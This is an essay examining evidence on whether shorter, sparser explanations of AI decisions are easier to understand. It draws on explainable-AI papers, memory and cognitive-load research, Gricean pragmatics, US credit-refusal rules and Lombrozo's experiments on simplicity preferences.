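# Are shorter explanations easier to understand? The evidence on explanation length and sparsity

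## The claim and its source

Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a treatment. The field of explainable artificial intelligence develops ways to tell people why a model produced a particular result. Anyone who builds an explanation has to choose how much to include, and researchers in the field often justify their choice by claiming that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Many methods for generating explanations are therefore designed to mention as few things as possible.

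In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a loan applicant, Alice, who earns $20,000 a year and would have been eligible if she had earned $35,000. That explanation changes one fact about her. Suppose the bank could also tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $24,000, had a slightly better credit score, owed $2,000 less, spent another year in her job and asked to borrow a little less. Both explanations can be true of the same model. Does Alice understand the refusal better after hearing the first or the second?

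The answer isn't obvious. The first gives her a single, distant target and no information about her credit score. She learns from the second that modest changes would have been enough, but she can't tell whether she needs all five.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The explanandum is the event, fact or decision being explained, in this case the refusal. A feature is an input to a model, such as income or age. Alice received two counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Sparsity is how few items an explanation mentions and, in a counterfactual, how few features it changes, so the one-change explanation is sparser than the five-change one.

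### What "short" and "easier" can mean

People may call an explanation short because it has few words, few causes, few features or few cognitive chunks, which are groups of items that a person handles as one unit. These counts can differ for the same explanation. "Your debt-to-income ratio was too high" is a short sentence that gives one cause, but it depends on two features, debt and income. A loan officer handles the ratio as a single chunk, while an applicant who doesn't know the term has to take in the debt, the income and the division of one by the other. "Your income was too low, because your employer cut your hours, because it had lost a contract" involves one feature of the model and three causes. A bank could also write a page about one feature, or list five changes in a line.

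"Easier to understand" is just as loose. Imagine an experimenter who gives half of a group of applicants the one-change explanation and the other half the five-change explanation. She could measure four different things:

- **Satisfaction:** how good, clear or sufficient the applicants say the explanation is.
- **Speed or ease:** how long they take over it, or how hard they say they had to think.
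- **Comprehension:** what they can correctly recall, infer, predict or do afterwards. She might describe a new applicant and ask what the model would decide.
- **Belief or trust:** whether they accept the explanation as true, or come to rely on the model.

Only a comprehension test shows whether people understood an explanation, and the choice of test matters. Miller reports the philosopher Scriven's argument that repeating facts is too weak a sign of understanding, and that a person who has understood can also answer new questions. Walton, who studies the structure of dialogue, built on this by proposing that the explainer test the listener at the end, to check whether the listener has understood or only claims to have.

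The four measures are likely to disagree. A bank may want Alice to accept the refusal while Alice wants to know why it happened, and Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve the bank's aim better. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) also found that, in conversations with AI systems about finance and health, long responses that were easier to read were not necessarily easier to understand. These were ordinary conversations, with no controlled comparison of explanations, so the result is more useful as a caution against measuring comprehension by ease of reading than as evidence about length.

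### From Verma and colleagues back to Miller

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers that propose algorithms for generating counterfactuals. They list the properties a good counterfactual should have. For instance, it should flip the decision, and it should not require people to change their race or country of origin. On sparsity, they say that a counterfactual should ideally change fewer features to be most effective, and they give a reason: "It has been argued that people find it easier to understand shorter explanations." They cite Miller's review, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019.

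The sentence matters because Verma and colleagues go on to build its claim into a loss function. An algorithm of this kind searches for the counterfactual that minimises the function, and they add a penalty for changing many features. The claim about human comprehension rests on one citation, but an engineer can use the function without asking whether the claim is true.

Elsewhere in the review, Verma and colleagues give a different reason for sparsity. They say that Alice, from their loan example, will find it easier to focus on changing a few things than many. That seems plausible, but it concerns acting on an explanation rather than understanding it. A person can understand five requirements and still find them exhausting to meet. Verma and colleagues also list user studies among the field's open challenges, because the usual numerical measures may miss the psychology of how easily a person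 can act on a counterfactual.

Miller's review surveys work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for people who build AI systems, and it opens with the complaint that most of them rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Its section on simplicity, 4.5.1, reports that people prefer explanations that cite fewer causes. The philosopher Thagard had proposed this as a principle, all else being equal, and Read and Marcus-Newhall found the preference in an experiment in which people rated explanations of a woman's symptoms. Ratings of probability and quality are evidence about belief and satisfaction, not understanding.

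There is a further mismatch, which I think matters more than the swap of one outcome for another.

The explanations in that experiment competed, since either one condition caused all the symptoms or several separate conditions did. People who favoured the single cause were judging which explanation was true. Alice's two counterfactuals are both true, and the bank only has to decide how much to tell her. A preference for single causes when explanations compete is therefore weak evidence about cases like hers.

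The citation points to Miller's whole review, and other parts of it come closer to the claim. Miller stresses that people leave most causes out of their explanations. The psychologist Hilton charted the causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes. Hilton argues that people select a few causes because whole causal chains are often too large to comprehend. This is the review's best support for the claim, and it does concern comprehension, but the comparison is between a brief selection and an entire causal history. Five changed features are far fewer than 30 linked causes, and a designer can't tell from this argument whether one changed feature is better than five.

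Miller also gives a reason for short explanations that has little to do with the number of causes. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so a good answer cites what differs between the two cases. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by five features: legs, stingers, eyes, compound eyes and wings. A user who asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle needs to hear only that the animal has eight legs. This answer is short because the question is narrow, and it would not help the user tell a beetle from a fly, since both have six legs. Miller writes that "it is not only the size of the causal chain that is important".

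Miller's review mentions mental effort twice. Miller writes that "the cognitive burden of complete explanations is too great", and later that giving more information than necessary would increase the listener's cognitive load. Miller supports neither remark with a measurement of understanding. The experiments described just before the second remark found that irrelevant details made people's predictions less extreme, which is a reason to cut irrelevant details but not relevant ones such as Alice's credit score. Miller also takes a rule of conversation from the philosopher Grice, that speakers should be as informative as the occasion requires and no more so, which means an explanation can be too short as well as too long.

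The closest statement to the claim is Miller's suggestion to designers that simpler explanations may build trust better than more probable ones if they make an observer more likely both to understand and to accept them. This suggestion is about trust, and Miller makes better understanding a condition without offering evidence that simpler explanations meet it.

Other results in the review suggest the opposite. When Leddo and colleagues asked people why Fred went to a restaurant, people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as likelier than either cause alone, although they rated a single cause as likelier when the action had failed. Of the studies Miller describes, the one by Kulesza and colleagues bears most directly on the claim because it came closer to testing comprehension. Kulesza and colleagues gave listeners explanations of why a music service had recommended certain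 songs, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered, and then asked why the system had recommended a song. Listeners understood the system most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took some effort to follow. The researchers advised designers to make explanations correct and complete without overwhelming people.

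Miller's review therefore supports a preference for fewer causes, other things being equal, and a warning against giving complete causal histories. It reports no experiment in which people understood more because an explanation was shorter. Verma and colleagues wrote "argued" rather than "shown", so their sentence is more imprecise than false. But it substitutes understanding for preference, and they apply it to changed features instead of causes. They also note that counterfactuals do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision, whereas Miller's evidence is mostly about answers to why-questions.

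### The claim in 2026

Researchers still present the idea as settled. Amgoud and Cooper write, "Cognitive science research shows that people generally prefer explanations that are short and concise." They cite three works, none of them Miller's. Their claim is about preference, which is the better-supported version of the idea. They use it to compare five types of counterfactual, and conclude that one, the necessary reason, seems more compatible with human preferences. A necessary reason names the part of a case that would have to change without listing what it could change to. In their example, a model recommends the beach on hot days, and the necessary reason is that the day is hot. This one statement replaces eight that spell out alternatives. For Alice, though, the equivalent would be "your income is $20,000", which gives her no figure to aim for, so she might well prefer the longer version.

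*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) makes the stronger claim that cognitive load is "directly related to explanation length and sparsity" and that lower load makes interpretability more effective. Its method changes 2.37 features on average. Three competing methods change between 11.87 and 61.62, and the paper dismisses them as practically unusable for clinicians. Few people would defend a list of 62 changes to a patient's data, but a contrast between 2 and 62 can't show whether the claim holds for the much smaller differences it also covers.

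Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, change as few features as possible "to make the explanation more interpretable for the end-user". They define sparsity as the number of features whose values differ between the original case and the counterfactual. Other papers use sparsity as the measure of understandability. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) does this for explanations of models that classify graphs (networks of nodes and links), by measuring how much of the graph has changed. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) does the same for images. Under this measure, a method that changes less is more understandable by definition, so no result could count against the claim that sparser explanations are easier to understand.

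Some recent papers are more careful. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) presents the idea as an "intuition that shorter explanations are more accessible". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Miller only for the point that people often focus on a few causes instead of the complete cause, which is what Miller's review says. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper on explaining decisions by showing people typical cases, asserts that too many cases immediately exceed a lay user's working memory, but also calls for experiments on how explanation size affects people's performance and response time.

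*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tests the claim as a prediction. The agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The explanations cite only what separates the chosen action from an alternative, which makes them significantly shorter. The paper predicts that they will lower cognitive load, so people will both prefer them and find them more effective. It tests preference and effectiveness separately because people may prefer explanations that serve them less well. An earlier study by Omeiza and colleagues, which the paper cites, shows why the separation is useful. People who received contrastive explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour did not understand it significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near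 miss.

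## Why length should matter: memory, mental effort and conversation

Researchers who expect shorter explanations to be easier to understand usually justify this in passing by saying that memory has limits, thinking takes effort, and people keep their explanations to each other brief. All three points are true, and psychologists and philosophers have worked them out in some detail, but the limits they describe are not limits on length.

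### Memory

Working memory is the small store in which people hold information while they are using it. The best-known figure for its size, seven, comes from the psychologist George Miller (not the Miller whose review Verma and colleagues cite). His 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, described two findings. People who identify one stimulus at a time, such as the pitch of a tone, can distinguish about six or seven categories. People who repeat a list immediately after hearing it can recall about seven items. Neither task requires understanding. George Miller also suspected that the match between the two numbers was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

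Other people based rules on George Miller's paper anyway. Tufte's web page *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, subtitled "Not relevant for design", reproduces a message in which Miller recalled that landscape architects had used the paper as a basis for local laws restricting numbers of items. The same page mocks a rule for slides that allows six words per bullet and six bullets per image.

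The psychologist Nelson Cowan later lowered the limit to about four chunks. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, that figure holds when people get as little help as possible from long-term memory and from grouping. Seven and four are partly counts of different things. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates seven with the unrelated digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, and four with the groups 911 007 101 123. A reader who recognises 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond doesn't have to store all twelve digits one by one.

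The count also changes with the material. The same paper reports spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four or five for colours and one or two for shaded cubes. The count also depends on how researchers score the test. In experiments described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan taught people pairs of words and then gave them lists to recall. Under strict scoring for order, people did about as well with four learned pairs as with eight single words, which suggested a limit of eight words. Under looser scoring, they did about as well with six pairs as with six single words, which suggested a limit of six chunks. When Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing, recall fell to about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or two. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that researchers still disagree about how to define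 the limited resource, and a designer who wants a number from this literature will have to choose among several.

Chunking weakens the claim more than the uncertainty about the number does. Someone remembering the letters CIAFBINSA has nine items to hold, or three after recoding them as CIA, FBI and NSA, which requires already knowing the agencies. Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of written language, in which people build words out of letters, phrases out of words and paragraphs out of phrases. A text can therefore get much longer while the number of items in the reader's mind stays about the same. Experiments with rules have tested whether giving people a newly defined concept helps in this way.

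Readers keep the gist of each sentence as they move on, and they can look back at the page if they lose something. People can follow novels, so working memory does not cap the length of a text they can understand.

If Alice gets her five changes in a letter, she can use them as a checklist. She can compare her income with the $24,000 target, then move on to her credit score, without ever having to remember all five at once. If a bank employee reads them to her over the telephone, five changes and their amounts may well be too many to remember.

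Rereading doesn't help much when a reader has to combine several facts at once. Suppose the bank's model lets low debt make up for low income, but only for applicants who have spent at least two years in their job. To work out her own position, Alice has to combine three facts, so understanding each sentence separately won't be enough. The memory argument therefore gives designers a reason to limit how many unfamiliar things a reader must combine at once. Three interdependent requirements might exceed that limit even when five independent ones don't. *Overlooked and Underutilized* asserts that too many example cases immediately exceed a lay user's working memory. That would be right if the user had to compare all the cases at once, but it is doubtful if she could look at them one after another on a screen.

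### Mental effort

In the 1980s the educational psychologist John Sweller used the limits of working memory to explain why some teaching fails. He had noticed that students could solve a mathematics problem by searching backwards from the goal and still learn little about that type of problem. He argued that the search had taken up the working memory they needed for learning. This explanation became cognitive load theory, which many researchers in explainable AI refer to, though few describe it.

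The theory distinguishes two sources of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many elements a learner has to consider together, not on the total number. A student can learn a list of 50 foreign words one at a time, but a short sentence in the same language can be harder because word order, tense and agreement all affect each other. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as a diagram with its key on another page or an irrelevant anecdote. Learning suffers when the two loads together exceed the learner's capacity.

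What happens to load when a designer shortens an explanation depends on what she cuts:

- If she cuts an irrelevant sentence, extraneous load falls and the reader loses nothing.
- If she cuts a relevant cause, intrinsic load falls, but only because there is now less to understand. Alice may find the shorter account easier and know less about the model.
- If she cuts a step that connects two others, she may increase the load, since the reader has to work the step out.

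The number of features is a poor guide to intrinsic load for the same reason. Five features form ten pairs, and a reader would have a lot to keep track of if every pair interacted. But many credit scoring systems award points for each feature and add them up. In a system like that, what Alice gains from a better credit score doesn't depend on her debt, so she can learn about the features one at a time.

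Load also depends on the reader. A definition of "debt-to-income ratio" helps an applicant who has never met the term, but a loan officer wastes effort reading it, matching it with what she already knows and discarding it. Guidance that helps novices can stop helping, or even do harm, as people learn more. Sweller and his collaborators call this the expertise reversal effect. The best length should therefore vary with what the reader knows, and researchers have tested this by giving the same texts to readers with different knowledge.

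This differs from the claim in the breast cancer paper *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations* that cognitive load is directly related to explanation length and sparsity. An oncologist may find six related measurements of a tumour easier to understand than two unrelated ones, because the six form a single familiar pattern.

Cognitive load is hard to measure. Researchers often ask people how hard they had to think, but this measures ease, and people could give a low rating because they understood the explanation or because they skimmed it. Without an independent measure, researchers may also be tempted to blame overload whenever people learn badly and infer spare capacity whenever they learn well. Cognitive load theory is a good source of hypotheses about which cuts will help, but it isn't enough to determine whether Alice should hear about one change or five.

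### Conversation

Grice's maxim of quantity is that speakers should say enough and no more. It is one of several maxims that describe how people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. Grice gave the example of a person mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

Grice was less sure of the second half than of the first. He allowed that saying too much might only waste time rather than breach cooperation. But he thought extra information could confuse people by raising side issues, or mislead them into looking for a point that wasn't there.

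Work on explainable AI tends to leave out the first half of Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to say enough. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, summarise the maxim, "coarsely" by their own admission, as an instruction to say only as much as is necessary. A designer who knew only that version would think the only possible mistake was making an explanation too long. Grice's advice to be brief belongs to the maxim of manner and concerns wordiness, so a bank can follow it by describing all five changes in fewer words.

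Hilton applied these maxims to causal explanation. In a passage that Miller and colleagues quote, Hilton points out that the verb "explain" involves three things: someone explains something to someone. How much to say depends on who is asking as well as on what is being explained. Miller and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones who opened a window. Three people could all ask "Why did Mr Jones open the window?" and need different answers. "Because he was hot" is enough for someone who expected him to leave it shut. It doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know why Ms Smith, who was sitting closer, didn't get up.

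Alice might likewise be asking why the bank refused her loan instead of approving it, or why it refused her but lent to a colleague on the same salary. Her income could explain the refusal, but it can't explain why the bank treated her and her colleague differently.

A contrast often makes a short answer possible, as it did with the spider and the beetle. Miller and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the explainer can then give a complete answer without knowing every cause. They also note that explainers can stop at one or two causes because listeners fill in the rest from their own understanding. People prefer causes close to the event, but trace the chain further back when they find a human action or something abnormal there. This is probably the best theoretical argument for short explanations, because it describes something people do all the time and explains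 why they seldom leave each other confused.

But a short explanation relies on what the listener already knows. When a colleague says she was late "because of the trains", her listener knows about timetables, commuting and the usual state of the railway. Alice has no comparable knowledge of a credit model. If the bank mentions only her income, she may fail to fill in the rest, which leaves her with a fact but no explanation, or she may fill it in wrongly. If the bank says she would have got the loan with an income of $35,000, she may conclude that nobody who earns less gets one, although she would have qualified under the same model at $24,000 with a few other improvements. Filling in the rest wrongly is worse, because she will feel that she has understood.

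The maxims themselves make mistakes of this kind more likely, because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice described a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. Readers infer that the student is no good at philosophy, because a cooperative writer would have mentioned it otherwise. Alice may likewise draw conclusions about four features that an algorithm omitted only to achieve sparsity.

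Miller and colleagues suggest that selection is useful when a causal chain has more than a handful of causes. They also suggest that some models may be simple enough to do without it, and that a diagram might show many causes at once.

### The case for saying more

Two arguments favour longer explanations. The first is that a short explanation can leave out a step the listener needs. "The bank refused you because you changed jobs in March" makes sense to an applicant who knows that the bank's model counts years in the current job, and that changing jobs resets the count to zero. An applicant who doesn't know this may think the bank is punishing her for being ambitious. Adding the missing step takes one more sentence, and it also lets her predict something new, for instance that a promotion within the same firm would not have hurt her application.

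The second argument is that added causes can make the explanandum look more inevitable. Suppose that a bank refuses 30 per cent of applicants who earn $20,000, and 90 per cent of those who also have a low credit score and high debts. Someone who hears only about Alice's income might reasonably ask why she wasn't among the 70 per cent. Someone who hears all three facts has little left to wonder about. In the notation of probability, with R for the refusal,

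P(R | low income) = 0.3

P(R | low income, low score, high debt) = 0.9

A detective or doctor who adds a cause to a hypothesis normally takes on another chance of being wrong, because three conditions can't be more probable together than one of them is alone. The bank hardly faces this risk, because Alice's income, score and debts are in her file and nobody has to guess them.

A sense of inevitability is a kind of belief, though, rather than comprehension. A bank could list ten true facts against Alice and leave her certain that no lender would have accepted her, without telling her how the model weighs those facts. The effect also depends on which facts the bank adds. If it mentions that Alice has never missed a payment, which is equally true and perhaps equally relevant, the refusal will seem less inevitable.

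### Four reasons for refusing credit

American credit law offers a rare numerical guideline for how many reasons an explanation should give. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell most refused applicants the specific reasons or how to obtain them. Lenders must disclose their principal reasons, but the regulation doesn't set a number. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that disclosing "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The same figure applies to the total number of reasons when a lender combines a scoring system with a human assessment.

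The agency gives no reason for the number, cites no experiment or theory, and doesn't mention memory, so the match with Cowan's four isn't evidence for either. The sentence is still in the commentary after amendments that took effect in July 2025 and on July 21, 2026. The CFPB's web page *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises two final rules from April and May 2026, which changed the law on discrimination and the data that lenders report about small businesses. The May rule dropped reasons for denial from those reports, but that doesn't affect what lenders tell applicants.

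The commentary is more specific about how a lender that uses a scoring system may choose its reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented figures for Alice, the calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Alice's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
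|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Credit history | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| Debt | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| Years in job | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Size of loan | 9 | 11 | 2 |

A bank that stopped at four reasons would leave out the size of the loan. Those four reasons are close to what Lipton and Hilton would recommend, since they explain why the bank refused Alice but accepted someone who only just qualified. Under the commentary, the bank could instead compare Alice with the average for all applicants, which could put the factors in a different order. Neither comparison shows which improvements would have changed the decision, so the four reasons are not a counterfactual with four changes.

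The figure of four reasons is guidance, not a strict limit. The CFPB also says that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't say what to do when there is a fifth. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors behind it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

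The rule is much less strict about what each reason contains. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with her creditworthiness. Four bare labels would satisfy the guidance on number, but Alice would still have to work out how each factor relates to the decision, which she is badly placed to do.

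BankersOnline, a trade publication, advises lenders to mention every weakness that caused a refusal, up to four, because an applicant is otherwise likely to think that anything unmentioned wasn't a weakness. Grice's readers drew the same inference from the teacher's letter, and it applies just as well to a fifth weakness as to a fourth.

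## Experiments on explanations with fewer or more causes

Most of the experimental evidence that people favour short explanations, meaning those with few causes, comes from one kind of puzzle. An experimenter describes some symptoms and asks whether people prefer to explain them with one condition that accounts for them all or with several conditions that each account for one. Psychologists have been varying this puzzle for more than thirty years, and they now disagree about whether people are responding to the number of causes.

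### Cheryl's symptoms

In 1993 Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and had an upset stomach. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* lists the possible explanations. Having stopped exercising would explain her weight gain, mononucleosis her tiredness, and a stomach virus her upset stomach. All three might be true together, or she might be pregnant, which would explain every symptom. People rated pregnancy as a better and more probable explanation than the three causes combined.

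This fitted Thagard's principle of fewer causes, but Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that other things were not equal, because the simpler explanation was also more probable. Suppose exercise, mononucleosis and the virus each have a probability of 1 in 10. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000, so pregnancy would be the better guess even if its probability were 1 in 100. Someone who had no preference for simplicity and only wanted to be right would have given the same ratings.

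Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked people how probable each cause was, so Lombrozo could compare the explanations' probabilities. In every scenario, the product of the three causes' probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause. Multiplying slightly underestimates the probability of the longer explanation because its causes aren't independent, since mononucleosis makes people too tired to exercise. Even so, the experiment can't show whether people preferred fewer causes or reasonably chose what was most likely wrong with Cheryl.

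An explanation with two causes can be more probable than an explanation with one. Suppose disease A causes both a rash and a fever and affects 1 person in 1,000. Disease B causes only the rash, and disease C causes only the fever. B and C each affect 1 person in 20, independently of each other.

P(A) = 1/1,000 = 0.001

P(B and C) = 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 = 0.0025

In a city of 400,000 people, about 400 have A and about 1,000 have both B and C, so the pair is 2.5 times as probable as A alone. A doctor who diagnosed A in everyone with a rash and a fever would usually be wrong. If B and C each affected 1 person in 50 instead, the pair would occur in 1 person in 2,500, and A would be 2.5 times as probable as the pair. To test whether people prefer simplicity for its own sake, an experimenter has to include diseases common enough to make the pair more probable.

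Lagnado did this in a 1994 master's thesis and found that people followed the probabilities. When the two explanations were equally probable, people thought them equally good. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and they almost certainly realised what the experiment was testing, because each of them saw the same problem three times, with the probabilities favouring first one disease, then neither explanation, then two diseases.

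### How much evidence people needed

Lombrozo set her version on the planet Zorg so that participants couldn't draw on knowledge of real illnesses. In it, an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. Participants chose the "most satisfying" explanation from a list of every disease and every pair of diseases.

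In the first experiment, 48 students answered either this question or one that compared two single diseases, one of them more common. With no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome over the pair. Only 17 per cent of those who chose it gave simplicity as their reason, while 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to account for the symptoms and another 39 per cent said that Tritchet's syndrome was more likely.

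Treda's puzzle tests satisfaction and belief, but it can't test understanding, because participants learned which disease caused which symptom before they saw the explanations. The explanations could only tell them which diseases Treda had. Lombrozo also didn't compare how well people could answer new questions after receiving one explanation or the other. She excluded people from one of the later experiments if they had misunderstood the causal facts, and other researchers have screened people with quizzes, so these experiments can't show that fewer causes improve comprehension.

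In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50. Lombrozo varied how common the other two diseases were across eight conditions, with 18 students in each, so that having both ranged from one-fifteenth as probable as having Tritchet's to ten times as probable. In the third experiment, 108 students saw the aliens instead of reading the totals. For each disease, they watched ten two-second screens showing a total of 75 aliens with their test results.

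| Probability of the pair compared with the single disease | Chose the single disease after reading totals | Chose the single disease after seeing aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | Not tested |
| 2 times | 67% | 56% |
| 10 times | 39% | 41% |

People did respond to probability, but well over a third still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable.

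To measure the bias, Lombrozo fitted this equation to the second experiment:

ln(odds of choosing the single disease) = a + b × ln(P(single disease) / P(pair))

If people chose each explanation in proportion to its probability, a would be 0 and b would be 1. A b below 1 would mean that they gave the figures too little weight, and an a above 0 would mean that they leaned towards the single disease before considering the figures. Lombrozo found that b was about 0.8, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, but that a was about 1.3. Since e to the power of 1.3 is a little under 4, people behaved as if the single disease were about four times as probable as the figures implied (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For example, when the pair was twice as probable, the odds on the single disease should have been 1 to 2. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 2, so we would expect two-thirds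 of people to choose it, and 67 per cent did.

The factor of four describes the group and is not a threshold at which each person changes their mind. A third of the students chose the pair when it was only twice as probable. The benchmark is also lenient, because students who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose the pair whenever it was at all more probable, so they would never have chosen the single disease in the last four rows of the table.

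Ignorance of probability doesn't seem to explain the bias. In the second experiment, 69 per cent of students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation, but they were barely more likely than the others to choose the pair. People might instead have assumed that having one disease protects an alien from another, which would make the pair rarer than the multiplication suggests. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), an earlier report on the project, tested this using a topic on which people assume the reverse. Of 20 students, 80 per cent thought that someone with one disease was less likely to have a similar one, but 80 per cent thought that someone who had read one book was more likely to have read a similar one. Other students then solved the puzzle with either diseases causing symptoms or books causing knowledge of facts. In both versions, 46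 per cent chose the single cause.

In the third experiment, Lombrozo also tested students' memory by asking them to estimate how common each disease was. Their estimates were very accurate on average, but students who chose the single disease when it was improbable overestimated its frequency, which was about 7 per cent. When the pair was twice as probable, those who had chosen the single disease put its frequency at 19 per cent, and those who had chosen the pair put it at 8 per cent. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent, although that difference alone could be due to chance. Recall is part of comprehension, and this was the closest the experiment came to measuring comprehension. The people who preferred the simpler explanation did worse, even though they may have been satisfied with it.

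The preference nearly disappeared in Lombrozo's fourth experiment, where the questionnaire also stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases. The pair in the longer explanation was 1.5 times as probable as the single disease, as in the third row of the table. About 73 aliens had both diseases in that pair, compared with 50 who had Tritchet's syndrome. Only 17 per cent of students chose the single disease. When students didn't get the extra figures but were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, 46 per cent still chose it. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity when they can't easily tell which explanation is more probable. If so, the preference should matter less to a bank that knows why it refused Alice and can tell her.

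### Causes and root causes

Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, suggested that people judge how simple an explanation is by counting its root causes rather than all its causes. A root cause is one that no other cause in the explanation explains. In Treda's puzzle the two counts are the same, since neither Morad's disease nor the Humel infection explains the other, so Pacer and Lombrozo invented new illnesses to make the counts differ.

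In one version, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. In another, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, and the symptoms appear only when an alien has both. Aliens can also get Tritchet's or Morad's without Hummel's. Participants chose between an explanation that began with Hummel's disease and one in which the alien did not have it.

| Explanation | Causes | Root causes | Share who chose it |
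|---|---|---|---|
| Hummel's → Tritchet's → symptoms | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Tritchet's → symptoms | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Hummel's → Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 2 | 2 | 17% |

People were about evenly split when both explanations had one root cause, and strongly preferred three causes to two when the three had a single root. If they had wanted as few causes as possible, they would have avoided Hummel's disease in both versions. The sample was small, at 36 people, because almost half of the 68 recruits failed questions that checked their reading. The explanation with three causes was also shorter, at 20 words compared with 23, because the one with two causes had to rule out Hummel's disease and add that the others had developed independently.

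People might have guessed that Tritchet's and Morad's rarely occur together without Hummel's, in which case they were again just choosing the more probable explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed another group 120 aliens with every combination of diseases marked, and analysed the choices of the 291 people who passed the checks. In the chain, people chose each explanation about as often as the aliens they had seen justified. In the version with three diseases, they behaved as if the explanation with one root had a starting probability of 69 per cent instead of 50. This extra support appeared only when the aliens didn't already favour that explanation.

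Lombrozo's memory result did not show whether people choose a simple explanation because they have overestimated how common its cause is, or overestimate it because they have chosen the explanation. In a third experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo varied whether people explained or estimated first, and concluded that committing to a simpler but less probable explanation distorts memory. In a fourth experiment, people preferred a single root cause more strongly when it was tightly linked to its effects. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that such explanations are useful because they store a lot of information for later predictions and decisions. For example, someone who knows that Hummel's disease causes the other two diseases knows which one to treat.

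Suppose Alice had lost her job, which reduced her income, led her to miss payments and forced her to borrow. An explanation that includes the job loss has four causes but only one root, while one that lists only her income, missed payments and debt has three causes, all of them roots. Pacer and Lombrozo's results suggest that she would find the longer explanation more satisfying. A program that counts changed features can't distinguish roots from other causes, and the job loss may not be among the model's inputs.

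### A cue to probability and a cue to fit

Puzzles in which every disease always causes its symptoms leave out how well an explanation fits the facts, which matters in real diagnosis. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) gives the example of a patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is common but seldom causes both symptoms, while allergies together with a stomach virus are a rarer combination but would explain both well.

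Bayes' theorem combines the two considerations. The odds on one explanation over another, given the symptoms, are the odds before seeing the symptoms multiplied by a ratio that measures fit:

P(cold | symptoms) / P(allergies and virus | symptoms) = [P(cold) / P(allergies and virus)] × [P(symptoms | cold) / P(symptoms | allergies and virus)]

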